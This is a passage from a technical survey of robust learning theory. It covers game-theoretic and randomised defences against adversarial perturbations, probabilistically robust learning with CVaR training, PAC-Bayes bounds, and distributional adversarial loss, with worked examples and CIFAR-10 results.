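Suppose one training input has two corrupted versions, z₁ and z₂, and f₁ errs only at z₁ and f₂ only at z₂. If the algorithm picks f₁ first, the weight of z₁ rises, so f₂ has the lower weighted error in the next round. The weight of z₂ then rises to match. The two classifiers alternate, and the resulting mixture is half f₁ and half f₂.

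The general proof compares the adversary's payoff with two benchmarks. In each round, the chosen hypothesis has the lowest error against the current weights. The optimal mixture has an average error of at most v against any weights, so at least one of its members does too, and the chosen hypothesis can be no worse. (Here v is the value of the game on the training sample.) The weight updates also ensure low regret: over many rounds, the adversary's average payoff is within ε of what it would have earned by using the best fixed corruption of each input throughout. Therefore

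risk of the mixture on the sample ≤ average payoff over the rounds + ε ≤ v + ε.

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) restates the original theorem, giving 4n·log(k)/ε² as a sufficient number of rounds for n training examples and k corruptions. For 1,000 examples, ten corruptions and ε = 0.1, that is about 921,000 rounds. But each round is a standard learning problem, so the learner never has to find one hypothesis that withstands every corruption at once, as RERM must.

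Performance on the sample must also carry over to new examples. The 2015 analysis required a finite class H and a sample size of order log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Attias and colleagues replace this with

(k·log(k)·d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to a constant, which also covers infinite classes of finite VC dimension d. At ε = 0.05, the factor due to accuracy falls from 160,000 to 400. They obtain the same form of bound for more than two labels, using a multi-class counterpart of the VC dimension.

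The factor k·log(k) arises because the loss on one example now depends on k points. Attias and colleagues show that taking the worst of k losses, each from a class of VC dimension d, gives a class of VC dimension below 2k·log(3k)·d. With d = 10 and k = 10, this bound is already about 980. For an image with 9^784 permitted alterations, it is too large to be useful in practice. The 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues avoids any dependence on k and outputs a deterministic classifier.

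These bounds are consistent with the failure of RERM on some classes of VC dimension 1. The construction that shows this failure doubles the number of weak points in each ball with every additional input, so no finite k covers all of it.

### An adversary who pays for each attack

The finite minimax theorem no longer applies when the perturbation sets are infinite. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies this case for an adversary who can move each input by at most r. Each classifier in the paper is the sign of a continuous function, and both labels occur with positive probability in every region of the input space.

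The learner and the adversary can reach a trivial equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose each label's inputs follow a bell curve, with the two curves centred at different places. An adversary with no reason to limit its perturbations can push every input as far as possible towards the decision boundary. This leaves the best boundary where it was, so neither side gains by changing strategy.

Many of these moves accomplish nothing, because the input was already misclassified or was too far from the boundary to cross it. Pinot and colleagues therefore introduce a regularised adversary, whose payoff is

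probability of error under attack − λ · penalty, with 0 < λ < 1.

The mass penalty is the proportion of inputs that the adversary moves. It can represent a limit on the number of queries or the risk of detection. An alternative, the norm penalty, is the average distance of the moves.

With either penalty, they prove that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In a narrow band on the side of the boundary that a classifier h labels 1, the adversary moves the label-1 inputs across the boundary so that h mislabels them. It leaves the label-0 inputs where they are, because h already mislabels them and moving them would incur the penalty λ. The band then contains only label-0 inputs, so the learner would do better to label it 0. Therefore h is not the best classifier against the adversary's best response to it. The argument does not apply to a classifier that gives every input the same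 label, because such a classifier has no boundary.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack, and that adversarial training will never reach a perfect defence. A deterministic classifier with the lowest possible worst-case risk may still exist, even if the learner would prefer a different one after seeing the attack. The absence of a pure equilibrium only rules out a classifier and an attack that are best responses to each other.

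Their second theorem compares deterministic and randomised classifiers. Let h₁ be any deterministic classifier with a boundary, and let h₂ be a classifier that responds to the optimal attack on h₁. The randomised classifier uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. If max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1, the regularised adversary's best payoff is strictly lower against this mixture than against h₁.

The proof uses an h₂ that gives label 0 in a band of width r on the label-1 side of the boundary and agrees with h₁ everywhere else. Under the mass penalty with λ = 0.4 and α = 0.7, the adversary's best payoff per example is as follows.

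| Example | Against h₁ | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1, in the band | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Label 0, in the band | 1 | 0.7 |
| Label 0, across the boundary but able to reach the band | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Label 1, beyond the band but able to reach it | 0 | 0 |

The second row improves because h₂ corrects a mistake that h₁ always makes. In the third row, the adversary still incurs a penalty of 0.4 for moving the input into the band, but the move now succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 1. The last row shows why α has to be large. Moving such an input into the band would fool only h₂, which is drawn with probability 0.3, too low to justify the penalty.

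The total improvement is 1 − α times the probability of the examples in the second and third rows. Since α must exceed 1 − λ, this is less than λ times that probability. The improvement the proof guarantees therefore shrinks to zero as the penalty does, and the theorem does not cover an ordinary adversary who can attack without penalty.

The result assumes a deterministic adversary who knows the data distribution, both classifiers and their weights, chooses one perturbation for each labelled input before the classifier is drawn, and is penalised for perturbing inputs. The claim that "any deterministic classifier can be outperformed" is true against that adversary. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that when the adversary is not penalised and there are two labels, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

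Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples against the first, then used the second for 20 per cent of predictions. Under a gradient-based attack adapted to the mixture, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 0.83 to 0.80. The robustness results were measured against particular attacks, without a certified bound, and later attacks showed that the training method was inadequate.

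### When both sides may randomise

Meunier and colleagues remove the penalty and also let the adversary randomise, moving each input to a random point within distance r. This does not help an adversary that already knows the mixture, because the average loss over perturbations cannot exceed the loss from the worst one. It matters when the adversary has to commit first, as the three-point example showed.

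Their main theorem is that the value of this game does not depend on who commits first. The lowest risk the learner can approach when the adversary sees the mixture equals the highest risk the adversary can force when the learner sees the attack strategy. The learner therefore loses nothing by publishing its mixture, as long as it keeps each draw secret until the adversary has acted.

The theorem assumes a bounded loss with a mild continuity property. The 0–1 loss has this property for neural networks with continuous activation functions, if an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. Under these conditions, the adversary has an optimal strategy, and for every δ > 0 the learner has a mixture within δ of its optimum. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is finite, or if its parameter space is compact and the loss has a further continuity property.

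This is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' result, which concerns pure strategies and an adversary who is penalised for attacking. It also leaves open whether randomising is necessary, since the best mixture is never worse than the best deterministic classifier but may be no better. Meunier and colleagues point out that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, and they describe it as an open problem to find the general conditions under which randomisation is needed.

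For a fixed list of L classifiers, finding the best mixture means choosing L weights. Meunier and colleagues repeatedly find an attack on the current mixture and shift weight away from the classifiers it fools. If the loss is at most 1, after T rounds the best weights found so far are within 2√L/√T of optimal on the training sample, plus a term for any inaccuracy in the attacks. With four classifiers, 1,600 rounds bring the first term down to 0.1. Computing the attack exactly is usually NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

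*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) simplifies the problem by restricting both sides to a finite list of existing attacks and defences. The game then becomes a table of payoffs, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. The solution is an equilibrium only for the attacks in the table, so it may not hold against a new attack.

The practical gains in the 2021 experiments were modest. With ten linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data, the best mixture was strictly better than the best single classifier only when the adversary's radius exceeded 2. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of neural networks had a little over one percentage point higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues warn that it is difficult to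 draw precise conclusions from experiments that require this much computation.

### The matching-penny gap

The existence of an equilibrium does not tell a designer whether mixing a particular set of classifiers is worthwhile. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues answer this question with an exact formula. For an example (x, y) and a mixture μ, they compare two quantities:

- V(x, y), the total weight of the classifiers that the adversary can fool somewhere in U(x), using a different perturbation for each if necessary;
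- S(x, y), the largest total weight of classifiers that it can fool with a single perturbation.

The matching-penny gap at an example (x, y) is V(x, y) − S(x, y). Suppose a mixture has three members with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If one perturbation fools the first and third and another fools only the second, then V = 1, S = 0.7 and the gap is 0.3.

The average of V over examples is the average robust risk of the members, since V adds up the weights of the members that make a robust error on the example. The average of S is the adversary-first risk, since the probability that a randomly drawn classifier errs at z is the total weight of the members that err there. Subtracting one average from the other gives the identity

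risk of the mixture = average robust risk of its members − average matching-penny gap.

The average robust risk of the members equals the risk when the classifier is drawn before the adversary chooses a perturbation. The average gap is therefore exactly how much the adversary loses by having to choose before the draw.

A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk among them. Suppose two classifiers have robust risks of 0.4 and 0.8, the mixture uses them equally often, and the average gap is 0.1. The mixture's risk is then (0.4 + 0.8)/2 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is better than the average member but worse than using the first classifier every time. The average gap would have to exceed 0.2 for the mixture to beat the first classifier.

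No choice of weights would help in this example. With two classifiers, a gap arises only on examples where the adversary can fool both, but not with the same perturbation. Let q be the probability of such examples, and let the better classifier have weight p ≥ 1/2. The gap on each of them is 1 − p, so the mixture's risk is

0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) − (1 − p)q = 0.4 + (1 − p)(0.4 − q).

Since the adversary can fool the better classifier on only 40 per cent of examples, q is at most 0.4, and the risk cannot fall below 0.4. Giving the worse classifier more than half the weight only raises the risk. In general, a second classifier helps only if q exceeds the difference between the two robust risks. A much weaker classifier is therefore unlikely to help, however different its mistakes are.

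Mixing two classifiers is more promising when they have equal robust risk, because any positive average gap then makes the mixture better than both. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points in which the lowest robust risk of any linear classifier is 1/3. Two linear classifiers achieve this, and choosing between them with equal probability lowers the risk to 1/4, so the average gap is 1/12.

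The gap is 1 in the most extreme case. This occurs when all the probability is on one point in the plane with label 1, and the classifiers are linear with boundaries that just touch the circle of radius r around that point. Each classifier errs at exactly one point of the circle, so each has a robust risk of 1. If the direction of the boundary is drawn uniformly at random, any perturbation chosen before the draw causes an error with probability zero, so the mixture's robust risk is 0. The deterministic rule "always 1" also has a robust risk of 0, but it does not belong to this set of classifiers.

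At the other extreme, mixing thresholds on a line never helps. If the correct label is 1, moving the input as far left as permitted fools every threshold that any permitted move could fool, and if the label is 0, moving it as far right as permitted does the same. A single perturbation therefore fools all the vulnerable classifiers, so the gap is always zero. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this more generally for classifiers with parallel decision boundaries.

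The identity gives some support to methods that train networks to have different weaknesses, so that an attack on one does not transfer to the others. Diversity widens the gap, but the training must also keep each network's own risk low.

### Adding noise and limiting how far the output can move

A designer with only one trained classifier can still randomise by adding noise to each input before classifying it. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much an adversary can change the distribution of the predicted label under this method.

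They measure the change with, among other measures, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let m(x) be the random label that the classifier returns for x. Suppose that moving the input by a distance of at most r changes the distribution of this label by at most β in total variation. Then for every permitted perturbation z,

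Pr[m(z) ≠ y] ≤ Pr[m(x) ≠ y] + β.

The adversary-first risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most β, as we can see by taking the worst z for each example and averaging over examples. For example, if the classifier is right with probability 0.9 on an unaltered image and β = 0.2, it is right with probability at least 0.7 on every permitted alteration of that image.

Gaussian noise guarantees such a bound for any base classifier. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the noisy versions of x and z follow two identical bell-shaped distributions with centres at most r apart. The total variation distance between them is at most

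β = 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Applying the base classifier afterwards cannot increase the distance, because processing two random inputs in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart.

For r = 0.5, the bound β is about 0.68 with σ = 0.25, 0.38 with σ = 0.5 and 0.20 with σ = 1. More noise gives a smaller β but hides more of the image, which tends to raise the ordinary risk. The guarantee limits only the difference between the two risks. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and tosses a fair coin has β = 0, but with two labels it is wrong half the time.

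The noise bound requires only r and σ, and it holds even when the base classifier is not itself robust. The matching-penny gap for mixtures, by contrast, depends on how the members' weak points are arranged, which is hard to compute for large networks.

Pinot and colleagues also show that the ordinary risk exceeds the risk on n training examples by at most β plus a term of order √(NK/n), where K is the number of labels and N is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the inputs. In high dimensions, N can be enormous. Covering all points whose p coordinates lie between −1 and 1 takes 10^p balls of radius 0.1, even in the norm that measures only the largest change in any coordinate, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the inputs does not always avoid this problem, so the generalisation bound supports the method far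 less than the bound on β does.

On CIFAR-10, the 2021 models classified more than 82 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Their expected accuracy was guaranteed to be at least 45 per cent under any perturbation of Euclidean length up to 0.5, provided the adversary could not see the noise before choosing the perturbation. The 2020 mixture's higher figure of 55 per cent is not directly comparable, because it was measured under a different kind of perturbation and only against the attacks its designers tried.

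## The case for random rather than worst-case perturbations

Rain on a camera lens, a worn microphone and rounding in a file format all alter inputs without anyone trying to cause a mistake. For such changes, a designer can replace the adversary with a fixed probability distribution and require the classifier to be right for most perturbations drawn from that distribution. The randomness is then in the perturbation, and the classifier can be deterministic.

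Let ν be a distribution over perturbations g, each of which turns an input x into an altered input g(x) in U(x). For a classifier h and an example (x, y), let q be the fraction of perturbations on which h errs:

q = Pr over g from ν of [h(g(x)) ≠ y]

Three losses follow from this set-up:

- the average loss is q;
- the loss at level ρ is 1 if q > ρ and 0 otherwise;
- the worst-case loss is 1 if h errs anywhere in U(x) and 0 otherwise.

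Suppose h errs on 2 per cent of the perturbations of some input. Its average loss there is 0.02, its loss at level ρ = 0.05 is 0, and its worst-case loss is 1.

Two classifiers with the same average loss can distribute their errors very differently. If one errs on 2 per cent of the perturbations of every input, and another errs on every perturbation of 2 per cent of the inputs, both have an average loss of 0.02. At level 0.05, the first has a risk of 0 and the second a risk of 0.02. Under the worst-case loss the order reverses, because the first has a risk of 1 and the second still has a risk of 0.02.

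Setting ρ = 0 gives a slightly weaker requirement than worst-case robustness, because a classifier that errs only on a set of perturbations with probability zero, such as a single point in a ball, still has loss 0 at this level.

### Why a few bad perturbations may not matter

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed the loss at level ρ in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* as a compromise between ordinary training, which produces accurate but brittle classifiers, and adversarial training, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Their premise is that a few rare perturbations cause most of the difficulty in worst-case learning. They cite research that locates adversarial examples in regions of small volume, and point to control theory and operations research, where engineers have long accepted designs that satisfy a constraint with high probability.

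They support the premise with a case that they can solve exactly. Inputs with one label follow a bell curve centred at a point c in p-dimensional space, inputs with the other label follow one centred at −c, and the perturbation is a uniformly random shift of length at most r. For a linear classifier, only the part of the shift that points towards the boundary matters. An adversary can put the whole length r into that direction, but a random shift in high dimensions has nearly all of its length in other directions. All but a fraction ρ of the random shifts move the input towards the boundary by less than about

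r · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √p,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ.

This distance is about 4 per cent of r when ρ = 0.01 and p = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose r = 1, the bell curves have standard deviation 1 in every direction, the labels are equally common, and c is at distance 2 from the origin. The best linear classifier then has an ordinary error of 2.3 per cent, a risk of 2.5 per cent at level 0.01, and a robust risk of 15.9 per cent. Robey and colleagues prove that the gap between the risk at level ρ and the ordinary error shrinks like 1/√p for any fixed ρ > 0, though it does not shrink for ρ = 0.

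The calculation also shows that the requirement is weak in high dimensions. Even if only one perturbation in a million may fail, the risk in this example rises to just 2.8 per cent, because the classifier still only has to withstand a shift of less than a tenth of r. A very small ρ therefore does not bring the classifier close to worst-case robustness.

### Training for most perturbations

The loss at level ρ jumps from 0 to 1, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. Robey and colleagues replace it with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which here is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. For the 0–1 loss, CVaR equals min(q/ρ, 1), where q is the fraction of perturbations that cause an error, so a classifier with q = 0.02 has a CVaR of 0.4 at ρ = 0.05.

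For each training example, the algorithm draws 20 random perturbations and adjusts a cut-off until roughly a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it. It then changes the network's weights to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed the cut-off. Finding the cut-off is a convex problem in one variable, however complicated the network is. Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation of each input, which is a much harder optimisation problem.

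Robey and colleagues compared the method with others on CIFAR-10. They allowed perturbations to change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and drew random noise uniformly from that range. The attack in the last column is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's loss. All figures are percentages of images.

| Training method | Correct on the unaltered image | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Correct under a PGD attack |
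|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CVaR training | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR training did best in the middle column and lost almost no ordinary accuracy. But the middle column is a noisy measure because it is based on 100 random perturbations per image. If a network errs on 2 per cent of an image's perturbations, it has a 0.40 probability of making at most one error in 100 draws and so passing a test meant to allow an error rate of at most 1 per cent.

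Robey and colleagues present ρ as an interpretable parameter, but the value used in training does not directly describe the trained network. They chose it by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, even though a value above 1 cannot be a fraction of perturbations. They found that larger values tended to give better results on random perturbations, and they suspect that training is unstable when ρ is small.

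### An attacker who looks for the bad 2 per cent

An attacker has no reason to sample perturbations from ν. If a classifier errs on 2 per cent of them, random sampling finds an error after 50 attempts on average, and an attacker who can follow its gradient usually needs far fewer. On CIFAR-10, the CVaR-trained network withstood the PGD attack on fewer than 1 per cent of images, no better than a network with no defence.

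Many classifiers, however, face no such attacker. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave ordinary accuracy more than nine percentage points lower than CVaR training and also did worse on random perturbations, so it was the worse choice for a designer concerned only with random noise. The requirement at level ρ is also easy to test, since anyone can estimate q by sampling, whereas failing to find an adversarial perturbation does not prove that none exists.

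This is a good reply for accidental changes if ν describes them well. Rain does not alter each pixel independently and uniformly, so a network that passes the CIFAR-10 test may still fail in the rain. The objection holds when somebody stands to gain from a mistake.

Smoothing can turn a low average error into a worst-case guarantee, as in the tolerant learner of Ashtiani and colleagues. For images, however, the average error would have to be far below 2 per cent.

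### A class where the relaxation helps, and one where it does not

In their summary of contributions, Robey and colleagues describe the sample complexity of learning at level ρ as the same as that of ordinary learning. Their theorem is narrower. For every ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, they construct a hypothesis class for which the number of examples needed to estimate the lowest risk in the class to within ε, at fixed confidence and up to constants, is

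- log₂(1/ρ₀)/ε² when ρ = 0;
- 1/ε² when ρ₀ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − ρ₀, the same as for ordinary learning.

The noise must have a probability density and must be able to reach every part of the perturbation set.

The construction adapts the 2019 class on which worst-case proper learning fails, replacing single weak points with small regions of error. Near any input, the errors of each hypothesis have a total probability of at most ρ₀. At level ρ₀ these errors never count, so all the hypotheses have the same losses and the loss class has VC dimension 0. The examples are then needed only to estimate the risk that the hypotheses share. At ρ = 0 every error counts, and the VC dimension is ⌈log₂(1/ρ₀)⌉ + 1. This is 8 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶, so the saving in this example is modest.

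Replacing worst-case perturbations with random ones does not make every class properly learnable. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ in [0, 1) there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn at level ρ. This holds even if the perturbation set U(x) is a ball in a standard ℓp norm and perturbations are drawn uniformly from it.

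In one example of the construction, ρ = 0.05 and two well-separated inputs, x₁ and x₂, both have correct label 1. Near each input, every hypothesis errs on a shared region of probability exactly 0.05. Some also err on a private region of probability 0.01.

| Hypothesis | Error near x₁ | Error near x₂ | Loss at level 0.05 on x₁ | Loss at level 0.05 on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
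| h₁₀ | 6% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| h₀₁ | 5% | 6% | 0 | 1 |
| h₁₁ | 6% | 6% | 1 | 1 |

All four patterns of loss occur, so the loss class shatters the two examples. The hypothesis class still has VC dimension 1, because all hypotheses agree on the shared regions, so no point there can belong to a shattered set, and no two hypotheses share a private region. With more inputs, the VC dimension of the loss class grows without limit. The rest of the proof follows the 2019 impossibility argument.

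The two theorems are compatible because they concern different, specially designed classes. In Robey and colleagues' class, the small regions of error stay below the threshold. In Raman and colleagues' class, the shared region brings every hypothesis exactly to the threshold, so even a tiny private region changes the loss from 0 to 1. The difficulty disappears if the threshold changes slightly. At 0.10, for example, all four hypotheses in the table have loss 0.

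As with the 2019 class, a majority vote avoids the problem. If three hypotheses have separate private regions, their vote errs only on the shared region, so it has loss 0 at level 0.05. Proper learning also works if ν chooses among at most K perturbations, because minimising the loss at level ρ on the training sample then succeeds with a sample size of order (d·ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε².

### Losses without a jump

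Raman and colleagues also show that proper learning becomes possible if the loss changes gradually. Write the two labels as −1 and +1, and define the average margin of h on (x, y) as

t = y · E over g from ν of [h(g(x))] = 1 − 2q.

The margin t is 1 if h is right on a random perturbation with probability 1, and −1 if it is wrong with probability 1. A loss is L-Lipschitz in the margin if changing t by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount. The average loss, (1 − t)/2, has L = 1/2, and the capped loss, min(q/ρ, 1), has L = 1/(2ρ), which is 10 for ρ = 0.05.

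For any such loss and any class of finite VC dimension d, plain empirical risk minimisation works. The learner picks the hypothesis in H with the lowest average loss on the training sample, and a sufficient sample size is of order

(d·L²·ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The capped loss is exactly the CVaR of the 0–1 loss, so this theorem gives some support to CVaR training. The theorem does not directly cover the neural networks in the experiments, because they are trained with a smoother loss and training may not find the minimum.

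The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of functions can match random signs on a sample. For a class F and m examples, it is

The empirical Rademacher complexity of a function class F on a sample (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m) is E[ sup over f in F of (1/m) · Σ over i of sᵢ · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ], where the expectation is over independent signs s₁, …, s_m, each equally likely to be +1 or −1.

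If this quantity is small, the average loss on the sample is close to the true average for every hypothesis at once. Raman and colleagues bound it in two steps:

1. The Ledoux–Talagrand contraction principle states that applying an L-Lipschitz function multiplies the complexity of a class by at most L. It is therefore enough to bound the complexity of the margins.
2. Each margin is an average over perturbations, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. This leaves the complexity of H itself on the perturbed inputs g(x₁), …, g(x_m), averaged over g. By standard VC theory, it is at most of order √(d·ln(m/d)/m).

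The result holds however complicated the perturbations are, because they enter only through an average. But the contraction step fails for the loss at level ρ, because that loss jumps from 0 to 1 as q passes ρ and so no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition. In the table above, h₀₀ and h₁₀ have margins of 0.90 and 0.88 on x₁, but their losses at level 0.05 are 0 and 1. Shrinking the private region brings the margins arbitrarily close together without changing the losses.

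Averaging can even make a class of infinite VC dimension learnable. Raman and colleagues' example uses the functions sign(sin(ωx)) on the real line, with perturbations that multiply x by a random number between −1 and 1. For any nonzero ω and x, the function's positive and negative outputs cancel exactly, so the margin is 0. The class is easy to learn because nearly all its functions are equally bad, with each wrong on half of the perturbations.

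### What RERM still guarantees

Although RERM fails as a worst-case learner for some classes of finite VC dimension, Raman and colleagues prove that its output is still robust to most perturbations. For any fixed ν and any ρ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk of the RERM output at level ρ ≤ lowest robust risk in H + ε,

given a sample size of order ((d/ρ²)·ln(1/(ρε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε². The learner does not need to know ν. Halving ρ roughly quadruples the main term of the sample size.

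The proof places the capped loss between two others:

loss at level ρ ≤ min(q/ρ, 1) ≤ worst-case loss.

RERM finds a hypothesis with a low worst-case loss on the sample, so the hypothesis also has a low capped loss on the sample. Because the capped loss is Lipschitz, it stays low on the true distribution, and the loss at level ρ is lower still. The capped loss is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

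The 2019 class helps explain why this works. Each ball contains many weak points, each belonging to a different hypothesis. Under any one distribution ν, fewer than 1/ρ points can have probability above ρ, so only a few hypotheses can fail at level ρ near a given input. An adversary could still find the weak points of the other hypotheses, but a perturbation drawn from ν will rarely land on them.

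The distribution ν must be fixed before the learner sees its sample. The guarantee does not cover a ν chosen after inspecting the trained classifier, since such a ν could put all its weight on a weak point. The guarantee is also consistent with the impossibility result at level ρ. For ρ > 0, every hypothesis in that construction errs somewhere near every input, so the lowest robust risk is 1 and the bound holds trivially.

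The same proof method shows that a proper learner judged at level ρ can compete with the best hypothesis at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. The term d/ρ² in the sample size becomes d/(ρ − ρ*)², which is 10,000d when ρ* = 0.04 and ρ = 0.05.

RERM also gives a worst-case guarantee when hypotheses cannot err only at isolated points. Suppose that whenever a hypothesis errs at a point in a small perturbation set, it errs throughout a ball that contains the point and lies inside a larger perturbation set. Then RERM against the larger set returns a hypothesis whose robust risk on the smaller set is close to the lowest robust risk in H on the larger set. Halfspaces meet this condition when the larger set has three times the radius of the smaller one.

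### A PAC-Bayes bound for average robustness

The sample sizes above depend on the VC dimension of the whole class. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on how far the learner's final distribution over classifiers, the posterior Q, is from its starting distribution, the prior P. The learner fixes P before seeing the sample used in the bound and chooses Q afterwards. Q can be any distribution over the classifiers and need not come from Bayes' rule.

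*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) uses the posterior Q as the weights in a majority vote, so prediction is deterministic. A predictor that drew one classifier from Q each time would be a mixture. The paper's averaged risk is the probability that the vote errs when both the example and its perturbation are random, and the perturbation's distribution may depend on the example.

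The bound first covers the average error of a single voter drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

true average error ≤ average error on the sample + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)] / (2m) ).

The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers h drawn from Q. It is 0 if the posterior Q equals the prior P. With a uniform prior over 100 voters, it is at most ln 100, about 4.6, reached when Q puts all its weight on one voter. In that case, for m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.040, compared with 0.034 when Q = P. The vote errs only when voters with at least half the weight err, so its averaged risk is at most twice the average error of a voter drawn from Q.

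The bound depends on the number of original examples, m, and does not improve when the learner draws more perturbations of each one. It also covers only the averaged risk, which Viallard and colleagues acknowledge can be too optimistic. They therefore define an averaged-max risk, the probability that at least one of n random perturbations fools the vote. If a single random perturbation of an input fools the vote with probability q = 0.02, at least one of n = 100 does so with probability 87 per cent. The averaged-max risk rises with n and never exceeds the robust risk.

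They also prove that the robust risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the random perturbed examples and the worst-case ones. This bound is useful only if the two distributions overlap. For a single input with one worst-case perturbation and noise spread continuously over a ball, the distance is 1, so the bound gives no information.

In their experiments, Viallard and colleagues chose noise that resembles an attack. They ran PGD against the prior's majority vote and then added uniform noise of at most 0.01 to each coordinate of the result. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using a vote of decision trees, with attacks of Euclidean length up to 1. After training against this noise, the vote had an averaged risk of 2.1 per cent on test data, and the bound guaranteed at most 6.5 per cent. An ordinary PGD attack produced a risk of 2.8 per cent.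 The two risks are close because the noise stays near an attack. They can differ widely when the noise covers the whole set of allowed perturbations, as the CIFAR-10 results show. The guarantee applies only to the chosen noise, and a stronger attack than PGD might do more damage.

### Noise in the benchmark only

Random perturbations can also make learning faster without making the resulting classifier robust. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, perturb only the benchmark. The learner receives clean examples, faces clean test inputs, and must achieve

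ordinary error ≤ min over f in H of Pr[f(x + σz) ≠ y] + ε,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. With σ = 0 this is ordinary agnostic learning.

Suppose half the inputs are at −0.1 with label 0 and half are at 0.1 with label 1. A threshold at 0 makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but under noise with σ = 0.05 it errs 2.3 per cent of the time. The learner may therefore have an ordinary error of up to 2.3 per cent plus ε, although a perfect threshold exists.

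The weaker benchmark helps because agnostic learning of even a single halfspace is computationally intractable without strong assumptions about the data. Hard cases rely on hypotheses that would no longer fit the data after small changes. Random shifts remove this fine detail, so a low-degree polynomial can usually approximate the shifted hypothesis. The learner fits such a polynomial efficiently by regression.

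The sample size depends on two properties of the hypotheses: the number k of directions in the input space that affect the label, and the Gaussian surface area Γ, which measures the size of the decision boundary. For inputs in the unit ball, Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain a sample size of

k^(poly(Γ/(σε))) · log(1/δ),

where poly stands for a polynomial. The input dimension does not appear, and the running time is polynomial in that dimension and the sample size.

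If σ is of order γ/√(k·log(1/ε)), the noisy benchmark is at most the lowest robust risk in H at radius γ, plus ε. Gaussian noise has a typical length of about σ√k in the k relevant directions, and at this σ it stays within distance γ with probability at least 1 − ε. A hypothesis that is right throughout the ball of radius γ around an input is therefore right under the noise with at least that probability.

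An efficient learner for the noisy benchmark can thus also compete with the best worst-case robust hypothesis, as long as it is tested on clean inputs. For intersections of k halfspaces, with γ and ε fixed, this reduces the best known agnostic running time from exponential in k to k raised to a polynomial in log k.

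## The case for an adversary who chooses among noise distributions

Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign can choose where it goes, but not the light or camera angle when a passing car records it. The attacker has partial control over the image, which is more than anyone has over the effects of rain but less than an adversary who sets every pixel. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) model such cases by letting the adversary choose a probability distribution over altered inputs. The classifier then sees an input drawn at random from that distribution.

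Let F(x) be the family of distributions available to the adversary at input x. The distributional adversarial loss of a classifier h is

E over (x, y) of [ max over u in F(x) of Pr over z from u of [h(z) ≠ y] ].

Suppose the sticker can go in three places, and the classifier misreads the sign in 1, 3 and 10 per cent of the resulting pictures, respectively. The attacker picks the third place, so the loss on this sign is 0.10. If the place were also random, with each equally likely, the average loss would be about 0.047. The worst-case loss would be 1, because the classifier misreads at least one possible picture.

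The formula gives the robust risk if F(x) consists of the point masses on U(x), each of which always returns one particular input. It gives the average error under noise if F(x) contains only one distribution.

As with single perturbations, the adversary gains nothing by choosing among the distributions at random, so a family of k distributions also covers every mixture of them.

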